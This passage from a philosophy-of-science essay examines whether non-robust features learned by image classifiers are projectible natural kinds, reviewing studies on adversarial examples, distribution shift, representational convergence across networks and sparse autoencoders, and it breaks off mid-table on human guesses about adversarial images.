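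To check the measure, Crawford and colleagues altered images with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in their network's training. A feature that the network uses on ordinary photographs should survive these alterations. Afterwards, the network still gave the false label to 95.1 percent of images from a standard attack. It gave the false label to only 3.9 percent of the images made by Nakkiran's method, and returned to the true label for 85.7 percent.

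Weak attacks relied on blind spots more often than strong ones. When the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 3/255, 32.3 percent of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.05. The share fell to 10.4 percent at 5/255 and 0.1 percent at 8/255. Blind spots can apparently be exploited with smaller pixel changes, but standard attacks mostly use features of the data when larger changes are allowed.

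Crawford and colleagues also tried a training method that favours networks whose error stays low when their weights change slightly. At 3/255, it reduced the share of attacks scoring below 0.05 from 32.3 to 8.0 percent. But the average change needed to manipulate the features that the networks shared stayed at 0.38, while training against attacks raised it to 1.61. The method removed many blind spots but left the shared features as fragile as before, which is good evidence that blind spots and fragile features are separate weaknesses. Crawford and colleagues still expect many attacks to lie between the two.

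Their measure also helps explain a result that led Li and colleagues to doubt robust features. Networks trained on photographs rebuilt to contain only robust features did poorly against strong attacks. Blind spots seem to explain few of these failures, since at 8/255 only 6.4 percent of the successful attacks on such a network scored below 0.05. Crawford and colleagues infer that the network had again learned non-robust features, perhaps because visible features consist partly of fragile ones. The photographs alone do not determine which parts of a visible feature a network will use.

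A feature can score high on the measure without belonging to the things in the photographs, because all five networks could have learned the phone's texture *f*. All five are also supervised, so they could share what Li and colleagues call shortcuts of supervised learning.

### Features that only some methods can detect

Suppose a collection contains photographs of berries, half ripe and red, half unripe and green, and otherwise alike. A supervised network can easily learn to separate them by colour. But contrastive learning often recolours pictures at random and trains the network to treat different versions of the same picture as alike. If the recolouring were strong enough, the network's representations would not distinguish red berries from green ones, and a classifier that used those representations would do no better than chance.

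By the standard that Li and colleagues propose, colour would then not be truly useful, although it is the best sign of ripeness in the pictures. The overall score is the lowest for any method, so a single method that converted every picture to grey would disqualify colour for every task. Engstrom and colleagues allow for something similar when they say that only certain network designs may be able to learn some useful features. The fact that a feature is useless to another method therefore does not show that the feature is not real, unless that method could have detected it.

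It is doubtful that masked modelling could have learned the non-robust features. The small changes that added these features to CIFAR-10 photographs averaged at most about 0.009 per pixel value, and pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25. The squared size of the changes is therefore at most about 0.13 percent of the pixel variance. A network that fills in hidden patches could ignore the changes and do its task almost as well. A supervised network had to use them, because the visible content of these photographs was unrelated to the labels.

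The altered photographs also broke any connection between the features and the rest of the picture. Perhaps the fragile signs of a cat normally help to predict the shape of its ears. In the experiment, those signs might appear on a picture of a truck, where they could not help a network fill in anything else in the picture. We therefore cannot conclude that they predict only the label, which would have counted against them on Valero's account of natural kinds. The poor transfer of attacks is better evidence for Li and colleagues, because the networks in that test learned from ordinary photographs. It suggests that other training methods do not make networks rely on the same fragile features, though it leaves open whether those features belong to cats or to the way people photographed them.

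Usefulness to many methods also does not guarantee that a feature is fit for induction. In the toy images of stars and moons, a network trained to fill in hidden patches would need to represent an object's position, and a supervised network could use position to predict the label. Position could therefore be useful to both methods, but it would no longer predict the label if someone moved the moons.

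## Whether non-robust features hold up on new data

A projectible feature should carry over from observed cases to unobserved ones, but researchers who disagree about non-robust features are often considering different unobserved cases. Ilyas and colleagues mostly tested their networks on new photographs from the same source as the training data, where non-robust features predict the labels well. Critics point to deliberate attacks, where these features fail by definition. Neither test shows how the features perform when conditions change and nobody is trying to fool the network, for example when a hospital uses a network on images from its own scanners. The guarantees of learning theory do not cover such cases either.

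### Medical images with noise and blur

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) compared all three situations using five collections of small medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and CT scans. For each collection, they repeated the relabelling experiment with random labels, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255.

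On ordinary test images, the new network reached 59.24 percent accuracy on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue slides where chance is 11 percent. It reached 81.62 percent on PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of chest X-rays with and without pneumonia where chance is 50 percent. Because the labels were random, the attack may also have added faint traces of visible features, as Goh found for CIFAR-10, but these traces seem unlikely to explain results so far above chance.

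They also trained networks against attacks, which should discourage them from using non-robust features, and tested every network on images corrupted by noise, blur, altered contrast and other changes. The table compares these networks with ordinary ones on PathMNIST and on OctMNIST, a collection of retinal scans. The figures are accuracies averaged over the classes.

| Training | PathMNIST, original | PathMNIST, corrupted | OctMNIST, original | OctMNIST, corrupted |
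|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Against attacks | 76.08% | 45.78% | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Discouraging non-robust features made the networks less accurate on ordinary images and much more accurate on corrupted ones. The networks that had learned only from non-robust features did little better than chance on most of the corrupted collections.

The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where training against attacks did not give the best results on corrupted images and the network that had learned only from non-robust features still did well. Yet an attack made the same network fail almost completely. So a feature that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change may still survive considerable accidental damage to the image.

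Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their corruptions were artificial and their images only 32 pixels wide. They also used a single network design and did not train any network on images with these corruptions. Such training might have narrowed the gap.

Their averages also depend on which corruptions they included. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, describe images in terms of low spatial frequencies, which are gradual changes in brightness, and high ones, which are fine detail. Networks trained against attacks rely less on fine detail, so they cope better with noise and many kinds of blur. But they do worse with fog and low contrast, which mainly affect low frequencies. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe change in contrast, training against attacks lowered accuracy from 85.66 to 55.29 percent. Benz, Zhang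 and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, explain this in terms of features, saying that noise mainly corrupts non-robust features, while fog and contrast mainly corrupt robust ones. A test with more fog and less noise might therefore have favoured the ordinary networks.

### Photographs that only one network gets right

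Non-robust features might also mislead a network on photographs that nobody has altered at all. *Natural Jammers*, by Jiaming Zhang and colleagues, looks for such cases among 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained against attacks, and sorted the photographs by which network labelled them correctly:

| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
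| Ordinary network right | 66.14% | 10.00% |
| Ordinary network wrong | 4.28% | 19.57% |

The ordinary network was more accurate overall, as is usual. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that training against attacks substantially reduces ordinary accuracy, even when the networks compared have the same design. But only the robust network was right on 2,140 photographs, the 4.28 percent in the table. Zhang and colleagues call these photographs "jammed" because they think fine patterns in them misled the ordinary network.

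To test this, they removed fine detail from each photograph by deleting its high frequencies. The ordinary network then labelled 31.8 percent of the jammed photographs correctly. A stronger filter lowered its accuracy from 100 to 23.7 percent on the photographs that only the ordinary network had got right. The network therefore seems to have depended on fine detail for many of its successes, and perhaps for some of its mistakes.

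To test whether the fine detail was misleading by itself, they then combined the fine detail of a jammed photograph with the low frequencies of another photograph that both networks had labelled correctly. The ordinary network gave the combination the jammed photograph's wrong label in only 0.17 percent of random pairs, hardly more than the 0.1 percent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. When they split a jammed photograph and recombined its own parts, the network repeated its mistake 99.9 percent of the time, so the procedure itself did not cause the drop. They conclude that fine patterns mislead the network only when they line up with the larger structure of a particular photograph.

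That conclusion needs a further comparison with correctly labelled photographs. If the fine detail of a correctly labelled dog also rarely made the network classify another photograph as a dog, the failure to transfer would not be specific to jammed photographs. The conclusion also cannot be true of non-robust features in general. In the relabelling experiments, networks learned useful patterns that an attack had added to thousands of unrelated photographs, so those patterns must have kept some of their meaning from one photograph to the next.

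### How much selection explains

The recovery of 31.8 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the jammed photographs are by definition ones that the ordinary network got wrong. Its score on them could not fall, so any alteration that changed some of its answers was likely to raise it.

Suppose that 4,000 photographs are so finely balanced that the network has an even chance of labelling each one correctly, and that any slight alteration gives it a new, independent even chance. The network will get about 2,000 of the originals wrong. If we alter those 2,000, it will get about 1,000 of them right, even if the alteration removed nothing misleading. If we altered the other 2,000 as well, it would get about 1,000 of those wrong, but we will not notice this if we look only at its original mistakes.

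On the photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, the filter lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 100 to 85.1 percent. It introduced about 4,900 mistakes in that group and corrected about 680 in the jammed group.

Other results also suggest that the ordinary network only narrowly misclassified many of the jammed photographs. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was only about 52 percent. When Zhang and colleagues cropped 2 percent from the edges of every photograph, 738 of the 2,140 jammed photographs left the group and 873 new ones joined it. Some of the 738 left because the robust network now misclassified them. But the ordinary network also began to classify some photographs correctly when the experimenters painted over a narrow border, which left the fine detail elsewhere unchanged.

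*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar effect in ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that one ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks slightly less accurate than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on the collection. Among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. The photographs seemed exceptionally hard partly because they were chosen from one network's mistakes.

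A fairer test would replace the robust network with a second ordinary one, trained from a different random start. Experimenters could take the photographs that only the second network labelled correctly, apply the same filter, and measure what share the first network then got right. If that share were also about 31.8 percent, selection alone could explain the original result. Only a clearly lower figure would be good evidence that non-robust features had caused the errors.

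### New hospitals, places and backgrounds

*Natural* shifts give better evidence about projectibility than artificial changes such as filters and added noise. In a natural shift, the new images differ because someone took them in another place or collected them in another way.

One direct test uses the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained only on relabelled photographs. These networks were more accurate on the later collection, CIFAR-10.1, than the usual relation between accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.1 would predict. The comparison is rough because that relation comes largely from much more accurate networks, but it gives no sign that non-robust features are unusually sensitive to a new collection.

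Most other evidence is indirect, because it compares ordinary networks with networks trained against attacks, which may differ in more than their use of non-robust features. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks. Since accurate networks tend to do better everywhere, they measured how far each network exceeded what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

$$\text{effective robustness}=A_{\text{new}}-\beta(A_{\text{old}}).$$

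Here $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are the network's accuracy on the old and new collections, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy that ordinary networks with the same $A_{\text{old}}$ typically reach on the new collection. If networks that score 80 percent on the old collection usually score 68 percent on the new one, a network that scores 80 percent on the old and 70 percent on the new has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

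Resistance to attack was almost unrelated to effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set (correlation −0.05). There were exceptions for other kinds of shift. For example, one network trained against attacks was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart on sculptures, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet's objects.

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images from several sources and tested them on a source not used in training. The table gives the networks' accuracy on unaltered images.

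| Collection | Ordinary, familiar sources | Ordinary, new source | Robust, familiar sources | Robust, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 94.7% | 80.2% | 92.8% | 75.3% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 77.1% | 58.9% | 72.0% | 52.2% |
| VLCS (objects from four photo collections) | 84.3% | 74.6% | 79.7% | 69.2% |
| TerraIncognita (wild animals at different sites) | 86.7% | 44.1% | 71.6% | 27.5% |
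| CAMELYON17 (tissue from different hospitals) | 97.5% | 93.6% | 95.3% | 91.4% |

When the data source changed, ordinary networks lost no more accuracy than robust ones. They should have lost more if non-robust features were specific to their original source. Both types lost 3.9 points in the hospital data, and the robust networks lost slightly more in the other four collections. The ordinary networks were also more accurate on every new source, although for the new hospital the difference was no larger than the variation between training runs.

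Chest X-rays give a similar result. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020) tested three networks on 22,433 X-rays from an institution that had supplied none of the training images. The ordinary network did better than one trained against attacks in the standard way, and about as well as a third that processed ordinary and attacked images with separate internal settings. Those separate settings may have let the third network keep using non-robust features on ordinary images, so its success does not show that robust features were enough.

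Robust features can also fail when conditions change. The landscape behind a bird is a robust sign of the bird's type because tiny changes to pixels can't easily alter it. But that sign becomes unreliable when the same type of bird appears against a different landscape. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that training networks against attacks can make them rely more on backgrounds.

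A small calculation shows why. Suppose two numbers describe each image. The animal's shape is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the background is usually +1.2 for dogs and −1.2 for cats. If a classifier uses only the shape, an attacker can fool it by moving the image a distance of more than 1. A second classifier adds the shape to 1.2 times the background. A dog in its usual setting then gets a total of 2.44, and an attacker must move the image by about 1.56 to reverse the sign. Training against attacks therefore favours the second classifier. But if a dog appears where cats are usually photographed, the total is 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, and the second classifier labels it a cat.

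Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern in a collection of images showing birds on land or water backgrounds. In training, 95 percent of the birds had the matching background. When the background did not match, all ten networks trained against attacks with a limit on the total change to the image lost more accuracy than ordinary networks, as did six of the ten trained against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel value. However, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) use a simplified model in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* to show that training against per-pixel attacks can reduce reliance on the background if the background matches the label only moderately often, or if the animal is easy to recognise.

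Resistance to tiny changes is therefore a poor guide to whether a feature will work in a new place. It measures how much an image must change to reverse the feature, not whether the feature will still predict the label at another hospital or in another landscape.

### Projectible over a range of conditions

The evidence is easier to describe if we stop asking whether a feature is projectible without qualification, and ask over which conditions it is. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a set of conditions, such as a group of hospitals, and let $\mathcal{D}_c$ be the distribution of images and labels under condition $c$. A feature $f$ works throughout the range if, for some $\rho$ clearly above zero,

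$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_c}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho\qquad\text{for every } c \text{ in } \mathcal{C}.$$

We can call a feature $f$ projectible over a range of conditions $\mathcal{C}$ if observations under some of those conditions give us good reason to expect $f$ to work under the others. Many non-robust features seem projectible over new images from the same source, and some over images from new hospitals. They are less reliable over ranges that include heavy noise, and they are not projectible over any range that includes attacks designed to reverse them.

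Scientists already treat predicates this way. "Boils at 100°C" is projectible for water at sea level, but at 2,000 metres water boils at about 93°C. People learned that the boiling point depends on pressure, and they now state the range over which the generalisation holds rather than conclude that the predicate is gerrymandered. This fits Valero's view that projectibility comes in degrees, depending partly on how wide a range of circumstances a generalisation covers.

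Non-robust features also seem to fail more gradually than grue, which would fail all at once at *t*. In the earlier example of a feature that averages 10,000 noisy numbers, suppose the camera deteriorates, which weakens the signal in each number but leaves the noise unchanged. The feature's accuracy falls from 99.87 percent to 97.7 percent if the mean drops from 0.03 to 0.02, to 84.1 percent at 0.01, and to 50 percent when the signal disappears. Someone who checked a few labels as this happened would have some warning, but no check before *t* would reveal that grue was about to fail.

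We should be careful about inferring such a gradual decline from an average, though. If three-quarters of a pile of green emeralds were first examined before *t*, the grue hypothesis is right for all of those and wrong for all the rest, which averages to 75 percent accuracy. A network's average accuracy on corrupted images could likewise combine success under some corruptions with total failure under others. To distinguish this from a gradual decline, experimenters need to report each condition separately and vary its severity.

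Treating a feature's reliability as relative to conditions also does not solve Goodman's problem, because no observation before *t* shows that green holds over a wider range of conditions than grue. The range can be defined in a grue-like way, for instance as one hospital's scans before *t* and another's afterwards. A researcher who has tested a feature in five hospitals must still decide in which respects a sixth has to resemble them before she can predict how the feature will do there.

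## Whether independent learners find the same features

Comparing independent learners is one way to find out where a feature comes from, and so where it is likely to keep working. Separately trained networks have no contact with one another, so a feature they all learn may come from the world, while features that differ between them may owe more to the individual training runs. Buckner's proposal to triangulate across networks relies on this reasoning. Agreement would also matter to Franklin-Hall, who thinks natural kinds are the categories that would serve many different inquirers.

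The reasoning fails if something else explains the agreement, and networks usually have a lot in common that could explain it. Networks trained on the same photographs can all pick up a quirk of the cameras. Networks with the same architecture process every image in the same steps and can introduce the same artefact. If they also share a training goal and an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), they can all find the same shortcut.

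Suppose that 90 percent of networks learn a certain pattern if it is really in the photographs. Suppose also that one architecture produces a similar-looking artefact in 90 percent of its networks, and that any other architecture does so in only 10 percent. If five networks with the suspect architecture all have the feature, we learn nothing about its source, because the probability of this is $0.9^5$, or 0.59, whether the pattern is in the photographs or is an artefact. If the five networks have different architectures, including the suspect one, the probability that all of them have the feature is still 0.59 if the pattern is in the photographs, but only $0.9\times0.1^4$, or 0.00009, if it is an artefact. Their agreement then favours a pattern in the photographs over an artefact by more than 6,500 to 1. The pattern could still be the texture from the dog owners' phones, since that is in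 the photographs too.

### Attacks that work on several networks

The oldest evidence that networks learn the same features is that an attack designed for one network often fools another. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that some images of handwritten digits altered to fool one network also fooled networks trained on a different half of the data. Ilyas and colleagues later connected this transfer with non-robust features. They trained networks of several architectures on the photographs they had altered and relabelled using one network. The first network's attacks most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these photographs. We would expect this if the attacks transfer because the networks use the same non-robust features.

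The networks in these experiments differed in architecture but shared a training goal and a source of images, even when they were trained on separate halves of one collection. A shared pattern of interference can also explain transfer, as in the small networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied. When Li and colleagues changed the training goal, attacks transferred poorly. Transfer is therefore good evidence against the idea that non-robust features are accidents of a single network, but weak evidence against the idea that they are shortcuts of supervised learning or quirks of an image collection.

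### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader proposal that networks with different goals, data and even media, such as images and text, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things.

Two networks' *representations* of an input, the lists of numbers they compute for it, may differ in length, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network treats as similar. For each of $n$ items, they find the $k$ items with the most similar lists in network $a$, written $N_a(i)$, and do the same for network $b$. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

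$$s=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_a(i)\cap N_b(i)|}{k}.$$

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each captioned picture, it found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model. The score was the average fraction of these neighbours that matched, which would be about 0.01 for unrelated models. Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also shared more neighbours with one another.

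Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, so training for many tasks leaves networks less room to differ. By the same reasoning, their hypothesis gives little reason to expect convergence in networks trained for a single narrow task, and they accept that such networks may use shortcuts detached from reality. Most of the evidence about non-robust features comes from classifiers of this kind. They also mention a confound that affects the whole field, the preference among researchers for systems that resemble people and designs that suit the available hardware.

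Their mathematical argument concerns networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together. In an idealised world, such a network makes the similarity of two observations $a$ and $b$ equal, up to a constant, to

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either, these probabilities are the same for pictures and for words. The two networks therefore learn the same similarities.

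We could not use agreement between networks to decide whether to project "green" or "grue", because replacing "green" with "grue" in the records would leave the learned similarities the same, as it would for the simple network of Saxe and colleagues.

### What the similarity scores capture

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons larger networks can seem more alike than they are. Some similarity scores rise with the length of the lists of numbers being compared, even for unrelated networks. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high by luck.

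To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues randomly mismatched the pictures and captions many times and found the score $\tau$ that only about 5 percent of the mismatched sets exceeded. They rescaled the real score $s$ to $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or to zero if $s$ was below $\tau$. For example, if $s$ is 0.16 and $\tau$ is 0.02, the corrected score is 0.14. When they applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more similar in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart items are.

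Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement between vision and language models about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be one of the few other vehicles. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the image-text agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement. The image-text score remained stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 percent of the collection. Vision and language models thus seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

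Koepke and colleagues also found that, among newer language models, higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer went with closer agreement with vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.66 with detailed human-written captions and 0.26 with short synthetic ones. With good captions, the highest agreement between a language model and a vision model exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same medium.

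None of these scores identifies individual features. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment that gradually pushed a digit classifier's neurons to specialise in particular digits. A measure of how the neurons were organised fell from 1.00 to 0.28 over the experiment. Three common similarity scores were still above 0.93 at a fifth of the maximum pressure. Two networks could therefore score as nearly identical even if one relied on a fragile feature that the other lacked.

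Networks that perform equally well can also learn visibly different representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), one CIFAR-10 classifier placed trucks between cars and ships, while another with the same design placed them between cars and horses. These classifiers had to represent all ten classes in two dimensions, which may have made the arrangement unusually arbitrary.

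When networks agree, their training often helps explain why. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) cites findings that networks are more alike when their data or tasks overlap, especially when both do. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that the training goal strongly affects whether two networks that agree on one collection of images also agree on others.

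Even if independently trained networks learned exactly the same features, that would not settle what the features represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs when the person sees a dog or a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it could represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. Both interpretations fit the state's correlation with what is in front of the person, and finding the same state in a second brain would not rule out either one. Landau and Keren recommend looking at what the rest of the system uses the state for.

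### Autoencoders that disagree about one network

Sparse autoencoders split a network's activity into candidate features that researchers can compare one by one, which seems to offer a more direct test. However, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that the results depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. An autoencoder has one direction for detecting each feature and another for rebuilding the network's activity from it. For each direction, they paired the two autoencoders' features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

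The autoencoders shared only 42 percent of their features. Larger ones trained on the language model Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others, and many of these had a clear interpretation. The overlap rose with longer training, fell as the autoencoders grew, and was higher for an older type of autoencoder.

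Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that the features these autoencoders find are basic units. When they added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones, some improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the network's activity, so it had been missing something. They also trained another autoencoder on the features themselves, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

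Training an autoencoder to use few features at a time encourages it to form compound features such as "blue square". Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, it activates only one. Whether "blue" or "blue square" counts as basic thus depends on the size of the autoencoder, much as whether "green" or "grue" counts as basic depends on the language. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, since biologists usefully describe the same organism at several levels.

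The autoencoders in each comparison were all analysing the same network, so their disagreement comes from the autoencoders, although these results are often taken as evidence that networks lack stable features. For example, suppose one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another uses (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), which are also at right angles to one another. The two sets cover the same space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so by the 0.7 rule they share no features.

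Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something similar in practice. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and matched features by a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose used. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75 percent of the others. The features that almost never reappeared contributed little to reconstructing the network's activity, but as a group they covered much the same region of the space in every autoencoder.

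Researchers can also underestimate how much two networks agree. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of small networks to store 64 features in fewer neurons. The two networks in a pair spread their shared features over the neurons differently, so even the best-matched neurons looked different. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature, and its nearest match responds equally to that feature and two others, their correlation is about 0.58. Comparing autoencoder features instead of neurons sharply raised the measured agreement in networks with 16 or 32 neurons, but lowered it in networks with eight. It also raised the measured agreement between the deeper layers of image classifiers.

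Shared training can also confound comparisons between the tools used to find features. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that one type of autoencoder seemed stable only because the copies had started from the same weights.

### Surface features and real patterns

Brill (2024), in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, gives a reason to expect independent learners to agree on some features and not others. He models data as clusters of inputs to which the same rule applies. *Context features* identify the cluster an input belongs to, and *component features* give its position within the cluster. Both follow the structure of the data, whereas *surface features* exploit the form in which the data arrive. Brill suggests non-robust features as a possible example of surface features, which he expects to be a small minority in large, general systems.

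The phone's texture *f* would be a surface feature in this sense, but networks trained on the same photographs could all learn it. Many of the unstable features in GPT-2 also seem to be surface features, since they responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Their instability across autoencoders does not show that separately trained language models would learn different ones.

Philosophers of science debate whether successful theories discover structures in nature or impose them. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) applies this debate to neural networks and argues that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge. (Of the five papers that Culcu classified, three treated learned structures as constructions, and none took the realist view that they are discovered.) The prediction is reasonable, but it does not follow that convergence shows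 a pattern is real. Convergence is evidence only to the extent that the networks would probably have disagreed if the pattern were not real, so it matters what else they have in common.

### Varying one source of agreement at a time

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) goes partway towards a better test by comparing 35 vision models that differ in architecture and training goal but use the same data. This can show when a feature is an artefact of an architecture, but not when it is an artefact of the cameras that took the images.

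A fuller experiment would vary the data as well. Experimenters could collect pictures of dogs and cats from two sources with different cameras, and combine each source with two architectures and two training goals. This gives eight combinations. Training five networks from different random starts for each would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance. The possible origins of a feature then lead to different predictions:

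| Origin of the feature | New cameras | New architecture | New training goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animals | Remains | Remains | Remains, if the goal can use it |
| The cameras | Disappears | Remains | Remains, if the goal can use it |
| The architecture | Remains | Disappears | May remain |
| The training goal | Remains | Remains | Disappears |

The experimenters should not rely on matching autoencoder features, since these can differ even within one network. If they have a formula for the feature, as with *f*, they can change the feature slightly in test photographs and measure how each network responds. If they have no formula, they can adapt the relabelling experiment by taking its two networks from different combinations and testing the second on ordinary photographs from both sources.

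The last column needs the most care, because a new training goal can also hide a real property, as in the example of the berries. The experimenters would have to check separately whether the new goal could have rewarded the feature. A feature that all forty networks learn could still come from something the two sources share, such as the way people pose their pets. The experimenters could test for that with pictures from automatic cameras.

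## Whether fitness for induction can be defined without human salience

Forty networks trained in different ways might all learn a feature that no person can see. If fitness for induction partly depends on what people notice, then being learned by all forty networks is not enough to make the feature fit for induction. If it doesn't, we need a definition that leaves human perception out. The term "non-robust" doesn't give us the start of one, because it already contains a human standard, even though it sounds like a plain fact about a feature.

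### Which changes count as small

An attacker can reverse the feature that averages 10,000 noisy numbers by shifting each number by 0.06. If the permitted shift is 0.01, the feature still has the right sign 97.7 percent of the time, and its usefulness falls only from 0.95 to 0.63. The same feature, on the same data, is therefore robust if the permitted shift is below 0.03 and non-robust if it is above.

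Whether a feature is robust depends on the kind of change an attacker can make as well as its size. Suppose the same images also contain the single strong number from the earlier example, which a shift of 0.06 hardly affects. An attacker who may alter only one number, but by as much as 3, like someone who puts a sticker on a small part of a picture, can reverse the strong number almost every time. The average of the other 10,000 numbers is robust to this attack, because altering one of them by 3 moves the average by only 0.0003 and lowers its accuracy from 99.87 to 99.85 percent.

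Researchers usually limit the changes to a size they expect to be unnoticeable, commonly 8 levels out of 255 for each pixel value. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey in which 330 people each judged whether 50 photographs of birds had been altered. They did poorly on the smallest changes, but recognised most of the altered photographs at 4 levels and over 80 percent at 8. In a survey from *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and altered photographs of faces side by side. They had three possible answers and were right 35 percent of the time at 4 levels, which is close to chance, and 60.8 percent at 8. Comparing pictures side by side should be easier, so the lower scores are probably due to the different attacks and pictures. There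 seems to be no single size at which changes become visible.

The limit also greatly affects how robust a network appears. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the first study labelled 91.67 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, 39.15 percent when the attacker could change each value by up to one level, 6.46 percent at two levels and 0.04 percent at four. Some of what this network relies on therefore counts as robust under a limit of one level, but practically none of it does under a limit of four.

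### Guessing what a network saw

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can guess the label that a network gave to an adversarial image. Their first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that the network AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, such as a round golden blob labelled a bagel. About 200 people chose between the network's label and the label of another pattern, and they picked the network's label 74 percent of the time. Seven more experiments varied the images, the labels on offer or the question. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which was often close to 90 percent.

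Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated the average agreement instead:

| Images | Alternatives | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, random alternative | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's second choice as alternative | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, all labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
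| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
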